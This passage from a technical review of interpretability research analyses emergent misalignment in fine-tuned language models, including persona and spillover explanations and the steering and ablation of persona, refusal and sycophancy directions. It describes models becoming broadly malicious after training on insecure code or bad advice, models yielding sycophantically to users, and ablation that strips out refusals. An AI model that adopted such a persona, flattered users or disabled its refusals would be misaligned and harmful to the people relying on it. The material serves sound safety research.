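Misalignment fell as the rank rose, although a higher rank gives training more freedom to change the model. Under full fine-tuning, the activations moved slightly away from the persona (cosine −0.10). The pattern may be specific to the 32B model, because misalignment in the 7B and 14B models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

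A random direction in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014 with the shift, and the persona direction's cosine of 0.17 is about 12 times that. But the squared cosine is 0.03, so only about 3% of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction, even at rank 1.

Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the misaligned persona whether the code was insecure or secure. Over four seeds, the average cosine with the persona direction was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, so the negative value reflects a general effect of full fine-tuning on this code. With LoRA, however, the cosine was positive for insecure code and almost exactly 0 for secure code. Drake and Eberstadt extracted the persona direction from LoRA models, which favors LoRA in this comparison, but that alone would not explain the difference between insecure and secure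 code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation, that fine-tuning may simply wear away the model's earlier alignment training. If so, the activations should move back toward those of the base model. They did, and the shift had cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction from the base model to the chat model. But the shift was about equally strong with secure and insecure code and with both training methods, so it cannot by itself cause the misalignment.

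### Adding the direction to another model and removing it

The cosines show only that LoRA and the persona direction are correlated. To test whether the direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. In one version, they took the direction from a chat model trained on insecure code and added it to the base model. Misaligned answers rose from 0.55% to 3.55%. A random vector of the same length gave 0.90%, and a sentiment direction gave 0.38%.

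Over three seeds, this transplant produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but broad, since misaligned answers appeared on all eight questions. A fourth seed was excluded because its model gave only one misaligned answer in 251 coherent prose replies, too few to compute a direction. The average therefore covers only training runs where misalignment had already appeared.

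The paper is inconsistent about which models can express the direction. Drake and Eberstadt explain the transplant by noting that steering mainly makes a base model incoherent. Yet the base model was one of the successful recipients, and in a later test it produced misaligned answers while the chat models resisted. The experiment supports the claim that the direction can cause some misalignment in a model that never saw the harmful data, but it doesn't establish how general this effect is.

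The reverse test required a model with enough misalignment to remove, so it used one that had undergone full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own persona direction in a band of layers lowered misalignment from about 21% to about 10%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the persona direction at all layers lowered misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

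Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model did not help, which suggests that each dataset brings out a partly different persona. To compare the personas, Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activation space so that directions along which all activations vary widely would not dominate. They then compared the directions from four datasets. Those for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from separate runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise alone does not explain the low values.

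### A cheap way to lower the loss

Low-rank training may cause broader changes than full fine-tuning because it is less flexible. With rank 1, LoRA can add only one fixed vector to a matrix's output, at varying strength. Learning when to leave a database query open to attack and when to give everyone access to a file may require several separate changes, but a push toward a careless or malicious author might make all the insecure examples somewhat more likely at once. Drake and Eberstadt propose that low-rank training reuses the persona for this reason, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the insecure coding itself.

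They tested this by measuring how the training loss changes when the original model's activations move along the persona direction. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about 0 for a random direction, so moving toward the persona makes insecure code more likely. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004. By then the model could predict the insecure code without the persona.

The slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% of the slope on insecure code, yet LoRA training on secure code did not move the model toward the persona. A favorable slope at the start is therefore not enough to predict where training will end up, and something else must explain why only insecure code leads to the persona.

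Other results fit the explanation better. During full fine-tuning, misalignment was at most 0.75% at all eight checkpoints, including one after only 11 steps, when the model still gave most of its answers in prose. The share of insecure code rose from 3.1% to 13.9% within 67 steps. If the model had first adopted the persona and later suppressed it, misalignment should have risen and then fallen.

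The size of the update does not explain the difference either. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and misalignment stayed at about 1% or less. But the stronger penalties also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, so this was a limited test.

Making the persona less useful during LoRA training reduced misalignment. Inoculation, which means describing the insecure code in the prompts as a legitimate security exercise, lowered the misalignment rate from 4.75% to 0.0%. Ablating the persona direction throughout training gave a rate of 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for ablating a random direction. The model trained with the persona ablated still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the control, so a model can learn this narrow habit largely without the persona.

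### Bad advice, and steering that backfires

Full fine-tuning does not protect against every kind of harmful data. It produced hardly any broad misalignment from insecure code, but bad medical advice raised the rate to about 22%. Drake and Eberstadt compared four datasets, with one training run for each on the base model and one on the chat model:

| Data for full fine-tuning | Explicit harmfulness of the data | Misaligned answers | Size of the loss slope after training |
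|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The most openly harmful dataset did not cause the most misalignment. Ranking the four datasets by the slope of the loss along the persona direction gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate, but an exact match would occur by chance 1 time in 24. The slopes were also measured on the models after training, so they may reflect the misalignment rather than predict it.

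Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the outcome in all these cases depends on the capacity of the update and on how far the dataset's natural solution is from broad misalignment. Code is far from it, so the model adopts the persona only when limited capacity makes that easier. Bad medical advice is close enough that training leads to broad misalignment even without that limit. But Drake and Eberstadt have no good measure of this distance. When they tried to measure it geometrically, the result barely separated code from medical advice. GPT-4o became misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code, which they can explain only by supposing that code is closer to misalignment in GPT-4o. Without an independent measure of distance, the same kind of assumption could explain almost any result.

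In their most surprising experiment, they fully fine-tuned the 7B model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the persona, expecting to learn whether the persona was involved. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave misalignment rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

This probably happens because the weights learn to compensate for the steering. Suppose the training data is easiest to fit when the projection on the persona direction is 3, and an experimenter subtracts 4 at every step. The weights must then produce a projection of 7 to end up at 3. When the subtraction stops after training, the projection is 7, and the model is more misaligned than it would have been without the steering. Ablation doesn't create this pressure because it removes whatever the weights produce along the direction, so producing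 more doesn't lower the loss.

An experiment on a different model size supports this distinction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small set of persona directions from the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B throughout LoRA training on harmful advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the harmful advice it was being trained to give. The persona and the narrow behavior may be hard to separate here, because giving reckless advice in one field is already part of being a reckless character. But Nadaf scored misalignment and harmful advice on the same alignment scale, so anything that made all answers more aligned would have lowered both.

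The evidence on training methods comes almost entirely from the Qwen 2.5 family. In Gemma 2 27B, Drake and Eberstadt found that training raised the rate of insecure code from about 10% to 21%, but raised misalignment only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be chance. The rates for insecure code in Qwen are also low enough for the judging model's mistakes to matter. Several seeds support the steering result and the comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, but not the rank comparison, the ablation or the four-dataset comparison.

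### Spillover between overlapping features

Minegishi and colleagues do not assume that the persona helps with the training task at all. They write an activation as a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code mainly strengthens the feature for insecure code, and so moves the activation by a certain amount a along that feature's direction:

Δh ≈ a · d(insecure)

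If the strength of any other feature j is the projection of the activation on its direction, the change in that strength is

Δfⱼ = dⱼ · Δh ≈ a (dⱼ · d(insecure))

The training therefore also strengthens features that overlap with the trained one, in proportion to the overlap. It does not change features at right angles to the trained one, and it weakens features that point partly the opposite way.

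Minegishi and colleagues estimated the overlaps using public SAEs. They selected the 100 latents most correlated with each of insecure code, secure code and toxic text, then averaged the highest cosines between the groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.209 between insecure code and toxicity, and 0.047 between secure code and toxicity. If training pushes the activation by 10 along an insecure-code direction, the formula predicts that a toxic feature with an overlap of 0.209 gains 2.09. That is about 4.4 times the 0.47 it predicts for the same push along a secure-code direction.

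They fine-tuned five models with LoRA and counted misaligned answers:

| Model | Overlap of insecure code with toxicity | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 11 |

Among the three Gemma models, misalignment increases with overlap, but this pattern does not hold across model families. Llama has by far the largest overlap but gives fewer misaligned answers than gpt-oss, whose overlap is little more than half as large. Secure code is also a problem for the account, because it produced 56 misaligned answers in Gemma 2 2B despite its low overlap with toxicity.

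A value of 0.047 is about what unrelated directions would give. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The largest of 100 such cosines averages about 0.05. So there is no sign that secure code is unusually close to toxicity, while the value for insecure code is well above chance.

### What the derivation assumes

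The formula uses the same direction to write a feature and to read it, which in an SAE means that the encoder and decoder have the same directions. Minegishi and colleagues state this simplification, but the encoder and decoder of an ordinary SAE can differ, which affects the result. For example, suppose the insecure-code direction is (1, 0) and the toxic direction is (0.209, 0.978), so that their cosine is 0.209. If the model reads toxicity by projecting onto the toxic direction, a push of 10 along (1, 0) raises the reading by 2.09. If it instead reads toxicity along (0, 1.02), a toxic feature of strength 1 still gives a reading of about 1, but the push doesn't change the reading.

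In a crowded space, a model cannot cancel all overlaps in this way. But it can also discard small readings, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do. The public Gemma SAEs similarly set a latent to 0 unless its reading passes a threshold. Spillover can cause misalignment only if it is large enough to pass such a filter.

The derivation also leaves out how training changes the weights. It starts with a push along one direction, but does not explain why training would strengthen the insecure-code feature on the evaluation questions, which contain no code. Minegishi and colleagues show that this happens in Gemma 2 2B. During training, the model's activations on these questions became more similar to both insecure and toxic features, and misaligned answers increased. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would training that reused a toxic persona because doing so lowered the loss.

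The choice of latents raises another doubt. To find the ones for insecure code, the researchers followed each example with a request to classify it as insecure or secure, and recorded the activations on the last token. Those activations may represent a general judgment that something is bad. A latent for that judgment could also respond to toxic text and so end up in both groups. Any shared latent has a cosine of 1 with itself, and 17 shared latents out of 100 would be enough to raise an average of 0.047 to 0.209. The paper mentions no step that excludes them. If shared latents account for much of the overlap, then the overlap reflects a feature common to both kinds of data rather than two features competing for space.

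### Filtering the training data

If overlap with toxic features causes the spread, removing the training examples closest to those features should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, used different methods to choose half of the examples for removal, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts insecure code, so lower perplexity means better performance on the narrow task.

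| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half that a language model rated most dangerous removed | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Filtering by toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the count from 62 to 27, while random removal lowered it to 53. The method finds harmful examples, but in the smaller model, a language model that rated the code directly did almost as well.

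If the filter removed more insecure code than random removal would, any explanation of emergent misalignment would predict less of it. The perplexity figures are some evidence against the filter having done so, since the model predicted insecure code about as well after filtering by toxic features as after random removal. But perplexity mostly measures how well the model predicts ordinary programming syntax. A count of the insecure examples each filter removed would be better evidence.

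Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. As a more direct test, they suggest changing the overlap between features and seeing whether misalignment changes with it. The filtering experiment changes the data and leaves the overlaps as they are.

### Where the two accounts disagree

In both accounts, misalignment spreads through directions the model already has. In the spillover account, toxicity rises even if it has no effect on the training loss, whereas in Drake and Eberstadt's account it rises because it lowers that loss. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made every set of incorrect advice easier to predict, which favors Drake and Eberstadt's account.

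The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is also evidence against the spillover account. Both methods start from the same model, with the same overlaps between features. If learning to write insecure code is enough to strengthen toxic features, full fine-tuning should have strengthened them, because it taught the habit at least as well as LoRA did. To explain why it didn't, the spillover account needs a further assumption, that full fine-tuning teaches the habit without moving activations along the same feature. Minegishi and colleagues used only LoRA, so their experiments don't test this assumption.

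The two explanations could still work together because overlap is symmetric. With a cosine of 0.209, a push of 1 along the toxic direction also raises the insecure-code feature by 0.209, which could be one reason the persona lowers the loss. But the same push along the insecure-code direction would raise that feature by 1, almost five times as much. Overlap alone therefore cannot make the persona the more efficient way to lower the loss. The persona would need some other advantage that outweighs this difference, such as a larger effect on later layers.

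Both accounts may leave out some influences. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compares prompts instead of features in Qwen 2.5 models trained with LoRA. Fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more similar when the activations for the two kinds of prompt already overlapped before training. Misalignment may therefore spread more easily to some questions because the model processes them like the training prompts, regardless of where its toxic features lie.

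How well the model knew the task before fine-tuning may also matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment with six synthetic tasks, each in five domains. Misalignment spread further across domains on tasks that the original model performed more accurately. This may be because a well-learned task uses the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others. The experiment covered only six tasks, and it measured how misalignment on a single task spreads across domains, which is narrower than a change of character.

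### Shared attention heads and shared weight changes

If different kinds of harmful data lead training to the same persona, the resulting models should have changed in similar places. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this in three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B trained with LoRA on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a trained model into the original and measured how far this moved a later layer's activation toward the trained model's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked among the top five in all three models. Three randomly chosen sets of five would share about 0.001 heads on average.

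They then replaced the output of each trained model's own top five heads with the original model's output, and compared this with replacing random heads in the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

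Moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one trained model to another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of those heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore have similar effects in all three models. However, these tests used only nine prompts. The directions for all three models also came from the same pairs of answers, written by the medical model, and this may make the models look more alike than they are. Shared heads also do not strictly prove shared weight changes, because a head's output also changes when earlier layers alter its input.

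Nadaf examined the weights more directly, using published LoRA versions of Qwen 2.5 14B trained on the same three kinds of advice. Nadaf constructed a shared set of eight directions from their weight changes and found that fine-tuning concentrated its changes there about a hundred times more than chance would predict. Some concentration is unavoidable because the directions came from such changes. Adding together the LoRA changes from four separately trained models also shifted the model toward misaligned answers less than three of the four did individually. This is another sign of overlap, since changes to unrelated weights should add up better.

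Blocking the shared weight directions during training reduced the share of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, though it lowered the preference for such answers more than blocking a random set of directions did. Most of the misalignment can evidently develop through other weights.

The effects on activations are more uniform. Nadaf compared how the three published models had shifted the activations and found a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random LoRA changes. This is hard to explain by spillover alone. If the features for bad medical and bad financial advice each overlapped with toxicity by 0.27 and had nothing else in common, their overlap with each other would be only about 0.07 (0.27²). Training would then move the activations in largely different directions that shared only a small toxic component.

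However, all three datasets consist of harmful advice in a similar style, so the common shift might represent bad advice in general rather than a malicious character. The 0.90 may also overstate the similarity, because Drake and Eberstadt found low cosines between persona directions after rescaling. The cosine between their directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

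## Whether the directions exist before post-training

Drake and Eberstadt's account of emergent misalignment and the spillover account both assume that fine-tuning acts on directions the model already has. If the same is true of refusal and sycophancy, then late learning cannot explain why their directions are not in superposition. A direction that formed during pretraining had to share space with everything else the model was learning at the time.

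Post-training can introduce a new behavior even if the base model already has the corresponding direction. A base model might represent that a request is harmful without this making a refusal more likely. Or the representation might be able to trigger refusal text, but the model rarely refuses because nothing in the prompt suggests a cautious assistant. The representation, its connection to the output and the behavior can therefore appear at different times, and most experiments test only one or two of them.

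### The chat model's refusal direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models, then measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing direction instead of creating one.

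The researchers did not steer the base models, so this test covers only the representation. They also read the activations at a line break directly after the instruction, close to where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations reflect harmfulness. The base models may therefore recognize harmful requests without any tendency to decline them.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, in a format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction to the base model's activations raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and ablating the direction removed nearly all refusals. The direction therefore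 controls refusal in these two models before any chat training.

However, Qwen and Gemma may not be base models in the traditional sense. Both were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that the pretraining set for Qwen 2, the next version, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining set for Gemma 2. Directions that appear to exist before post-training could therefore come partly from post-training data that was included in pretraining.

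LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and some only claimed that it did not understand. Adding a refusal direction made the base model refuse more, but ablation did not work. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablation worked only with Vicuna's own direction. Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changed the mechanism more in this model, although LLaMA 1 is also less capable than the other two, which could explain the difference.

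The discussion below the post includes a result for Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain format and 100% when the prompt first introduced a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. A low refusal rate in a base model can therefore be due to the prompt as much as to the lack of a refusal mechanism.

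### The base model's direction in chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse transfer. They computed a difference in means from the base model's activations and used it to steer post-trained models. They ablated this direction for harmful requests and added it for harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests refused. Without steering, the four models refused at most 3% of the harmless requests.

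| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, own direction ablated | Harmful, base direction ablated | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |

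The base model's refusal direction had little effect in Llama Instruct or Gemma in either test. In Llama, its cosine similarity with the directions from the two post-trained models was also very low. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

Two results do not fit this conclusion well. Adding the base direction made the fine-tuned Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests, and ablating it in Qwen cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. The Qwen ablation removed most refusals, which is substantial transfer, although Du and colleagues count Qwen among the failures. For Llama, they suggest that supervised fine-tuning made the model prone to refuse and that later preference training reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But the fine-tuned Llama was trained separately on the Tülu 3 data, and the Instruct model is Meta's own release, so comparing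 them cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

The direction from the fine-tuned Llama worked much better in the Instruct model than the base direction did. Adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and ablating it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests to 36%. Two separate post-training runs had therefore produced similar directions. Either something in the base model makes such a direction likely, or the two sets of refusal examples were similar.

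### How both results can hold

Arditi and colleagues took a direction from the chat model and measured the base model's activations along it, whereas Du and colleagues took a direction from the base model and used it in the chat model. The two tests can give different results for the same two models. Suppose activations have two entries and the chat model refuses when the first is large, so its refusal direction is r = (1, 0). In the base model, activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones by (1, 3) on average, where the second entry represents something else, such as an unpleasant subject. The average difference along r is 1, so the chat direction separates the two kinds of request in the base model.

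The base model's own difference in means, however, has a cosine of only 0.32 with r. If a harmful request shifts the chat model's activation by (4, 0), ablating the base direction leaves 3.6 of the 4 along r, and the chat model still refuses. A direction from the chat model can control the base model, provided the base model already produces refusals from the first entry. This matches the experiments in Gemma, where the chat direction worked in the base model but the base direction failed in the chat model.

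In this example, the base model has the relevant direction, but a difference in means mixes it with other things. Llama provides some evidence of such mixing. Adding the base direction to the base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but ablating it lowered refusals of harmful ones only from 21% to 17%, so the direction fails the ablation half of the test for control even in the model it came from. The procedure for selecting a direction also has little data to use when a model seldom refuses.

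Smaller differences in method may contribute. In Llama, the chosen base direction comes from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt and the Instruct direction from the last one. Du and colleagues also added each vector at its natural length, so a short vector from the base model would change the activations less. Neither difference explains the result in Gemma, where both directions come from the same layer and token and where length makes no difference to ablation.

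Du and colleagues did find that a truthfulness direction transfers well from the base model. They computed it from true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and in Llama it steered the post-trained models about as well as their own truthfulness directions did. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete reversal of the model's verdict), the two kinds of direction differed by at most 0.04. Their procedure can thus detect an inherited direction. But the true and false statements are nearly identical in form, whereas the harmful and harmless requests come from two unrelated collections, so the contrast with refusal may partly reflect how cleanly the examples isolate each property.

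### Refusal in successive OLMo checkpoints

Comparing only base and chat models leaves out the training stages in between. Labunets examined five published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimization (DPO, a form of preference training), an intermediate checkpoint from reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. For each checkpoint, he computed refusal directions from 60 harmful prompts and measured how much ablation lowered the refusal rate.

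The base model refused little, and ablation changed almost nothing. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. The model had a working direction after supervised fine-tuning, but ablating it removed much less refusal than ablation did in the checkpoints that followed. Similarly, ablating the fine-tuned Llama's own direction left 79% of its refusals in place, as the table above shows.

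The refusal direction changed very little after supervised fine-tuning. At that stage, its cosine similarity with the final direction was already high across layers, and its length was about the same. Ablation had a larger effect at later checkpoints, which must be due to something else, perhaps a change in how strongly later layers depend on the direction or the loss of other routes to refusal. Labunets warns that the checkpoints differ in their objectives, data and optimization, so the comparison does not show that preference training caused the increase.

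The base model result is also weaker than it looks, because ablation cannot lower a refusal rate that is already near zero. The result would be the same whether the direction was missing or present but unused. Adding the final direction to the base model, as Kissane and colleagues did with Qwen and Gemma, would distinguish these cases.

### Persona directions in a model that cannot follow instructions

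*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the directions for four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through pretraining. The study used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, spaced most closely at the start, and repeated the analysis on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

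An experimenter can instruct a chat model to show a trait and compute a difference in means from its replies. A base model may ignore the instruction, so the researchers describe a character instead. One prompt states that Alex intends to cause harm, and another describes a harmless Alex. The model then continues a text about what Alex would do in a given situation, such as after finding a neighbor's wallet. Twenty situations and five wordings give 100 continuations for each persona. A second model scores each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that pass on both.

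For the continuations that remain, they average the activations over all the generated tokens and subtract the average for the opposite character. The result is the persona vector v. To steer with it, they add

c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation in the model they are steering and c sets the strength. This scaling matters because activations change a great deal in length during pretraining. The same c then gives a push of the same relative size at every checkpoint.

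The procedure works only if the model can write coherent text about a character. A direction might exist before the researchers can extract it, so the onset times they report are the latest possible.

### When the traits become steerable

The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor was barely steerable by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to how common and how simple the traits are, since malice is common online and humor requires a better grasp of language. In Apertus, directions were present at the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% into pretraining, and humor was easier to steer than in OLMo-3.

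How well a direction steered did not depend on how well the model played the character. At some checkpoints, few continuations expressed the trait, yet the direction computed from those few worked as well as directions from later checkpoints. The effects were moderate in absolute terms. In one test on evil, steering raised the average score by about 13 points, from 1.6 out of 100. Directions from dialogues or from stories about Alex had effects of similar size, so the result does not depend on one format of text.

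The directions also continued to change during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which is far above chance but still an angle of more than 70 degrees. As pretraining continued, cruelty for its own sake became more common in the evil continuations of both models. In OLMo, the sycophantic character also became less likely to respond evasively to a problematic view, but this did not happen in Apertus.

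### Early directions in the finished model

To test whether post-training keeps these directions, the researchers extracted them from base checkpoints and used them to steer post-trained models. Even directions from very early OLMo checkpoints had some effect on the final Instruct model. Directions from later checkpoints had a larger effect at the same steering strength, as would be expected if the effect comes from the part that early directions share with the final ones.

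Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through every stage of training, but their Apertus results fit this conclusion less well. Apertus was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. Evil directions from before the 13-trillion-token point had almost no effect on the chat model, although later ones did. Apertus therefore had a usable evil direction early on, but it differed from the one that works in the finished model. The impolite and sycophantic directions transferred better.

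The effect of steering changed over the stages of OLMo's post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, steering toward impoliteness had less effect, which fits the polite style of the example answers, while steering toward evil, sycophancy and humor had more. The researchers' suggestion that extraction is easier in instruction-tuned models does not explain this increase, because every direction in this test came from a base checkpoint. Either the fine-tuned model responds more strongly to the same steering, or the chat format gives the traits more opportunity to appear. Steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective after DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little further.

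All of these tests add a direction rather than ablating it, so they do not show that the finished model depends on the direction when it is sycophantic or malicious without steering.

### Sycophancy: how much, and on which questions

A sycophantic character in a story also differs from an assistant that gives in to a user. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured the second kind of sycophancy at 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each running from a base model's early training to a released model. Their main set contains 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.

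The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, calling the action wrong in one run and acceptable in another. The user then disagreed, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Supplying the first answer lets them compare a base model with a chat model from the same starting point. They measured the amount of yielding as

S = P(model drops its verdict after disagreement) − P(model drops it after a neutral remark)

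averaged over the two verdicts and all the accounts. The subtraction is essential for base models. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model dropped its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Its S of 0.24 therefore corresponds to about 70% after disagreement.

The amount of yielding, S, rose at different points in different lineages. In OLMo-3, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining that included instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint. In Apertus, S stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, post-training changed S by a median of 0.11, upward in some and downward in others.

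These figures depend on an invented first answer, which a model may give up more easily than its own. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 study in which models had to defend correct answers they had given themselves. The base models rarely gave in to a bare challenge, but models did so after post-training. The evidence for an origin before post-training is therefore stronger for following a stated opinion than for abandoning an answer under pressure.

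Two models with the same average can also give in on entirely different questions. Huang and Cai recorded how strongly disagreement affected each item and called the result an item map. They then asked how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts that of the released model. Some answers change easily even without pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone, then added its map and computed

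I = 1 − (error with the map) / (error without the map)

If the squared error falls from 100 to 15, I is 0.85. A map that contributes nothing gives 0.

In OLMo-3, K2-Horizon and Apertus, the value of I never exceeded 0.15 during pretraining, even where the amount of yielding was already large. It rose sharply in post-training. For OLMo-3's Think model, which reasons before it answers, it was 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.91 after DPO. For the Instruct model, it was 0.53 and 0.92 at the same two stages. A checkpoint taken shortly before release should resemble the released model, but closeness in training does not fully explain the rise, because neighboring pretraining checkpoints in most of these lineages predicted each other's maps poorly.

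Comparisons between models from the same base support the same conclusion. For Tülu 3 8B, which was trained from Llama 3.1, the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while the best related model trained differently from the same base removed 19%. Five versions of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model are an exception, because the base predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of their maps. Supervised fine-tuning, which these versions skipped, seems to be the step that replaces the earlier pattern.

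Huang and Cai also read the activations of base and related models. Adding these readings improved the prediction of the released model's map by up to 0.26. The earlier model's activations thus contain some information, not revealed by its answers, about where a later model will give in. Huang and Cai fitted the readout to the released model's behavior, so the result does not show that the earlier model uses that information.

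### What post-training adds

For refusal, post-training mainly adds a reliable connection between the direction and the model's output. Base models already separate harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's direction. In Qwen and Gemma base models, that direction already controls refusal, though possibly because their pretraining included instruction data. Supervised fine-tuning makes refusal the usual response to harmful requests, and later stages can make the model more dependent on one direction without changing that direction much. It is unclear whether the small OLMo base model lacked the connection or only needed a prompt that would activate it.

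Post-training seems to add less that is new for character traits. Their directions form early in pretraining and keep rotating as it continues, and post-training mostly changes how strongly the model responds to them. The toxic persona in GPT-4o is consistent with this, since Wang and colleagues found it with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model's activations. In Apertus, however, an evil direction worked in the chat model only if it was taken from late in pretraining, so a direction that forms early may not be finished until late in pretraining.

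The three stages are most clearly separate for sycophancy. Apertus had a usable direction for a sycophantic character at its first public checkpoint, but it gave in to users much more often only after supervised fine-tuning, and its final pattern of which questions it gave in on developed from that stage on. The character direction and the tendency to give in may depend on different representations, which would be consistent with several chat-model experiments. On the tendency to give in, Huang and Cai cite work by Gupta and colleagues (2026), which found that OLMo 2's directions for responding to a suggested answer were largely in place by supervised fine-tuning. Of the behaviors examined here, giving in to users is thus the best candidate for a direction that settles late, and chat-model experiments have also found that a single direction controls it least.

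## Narrow fine-tuning that can be read from a model's activations

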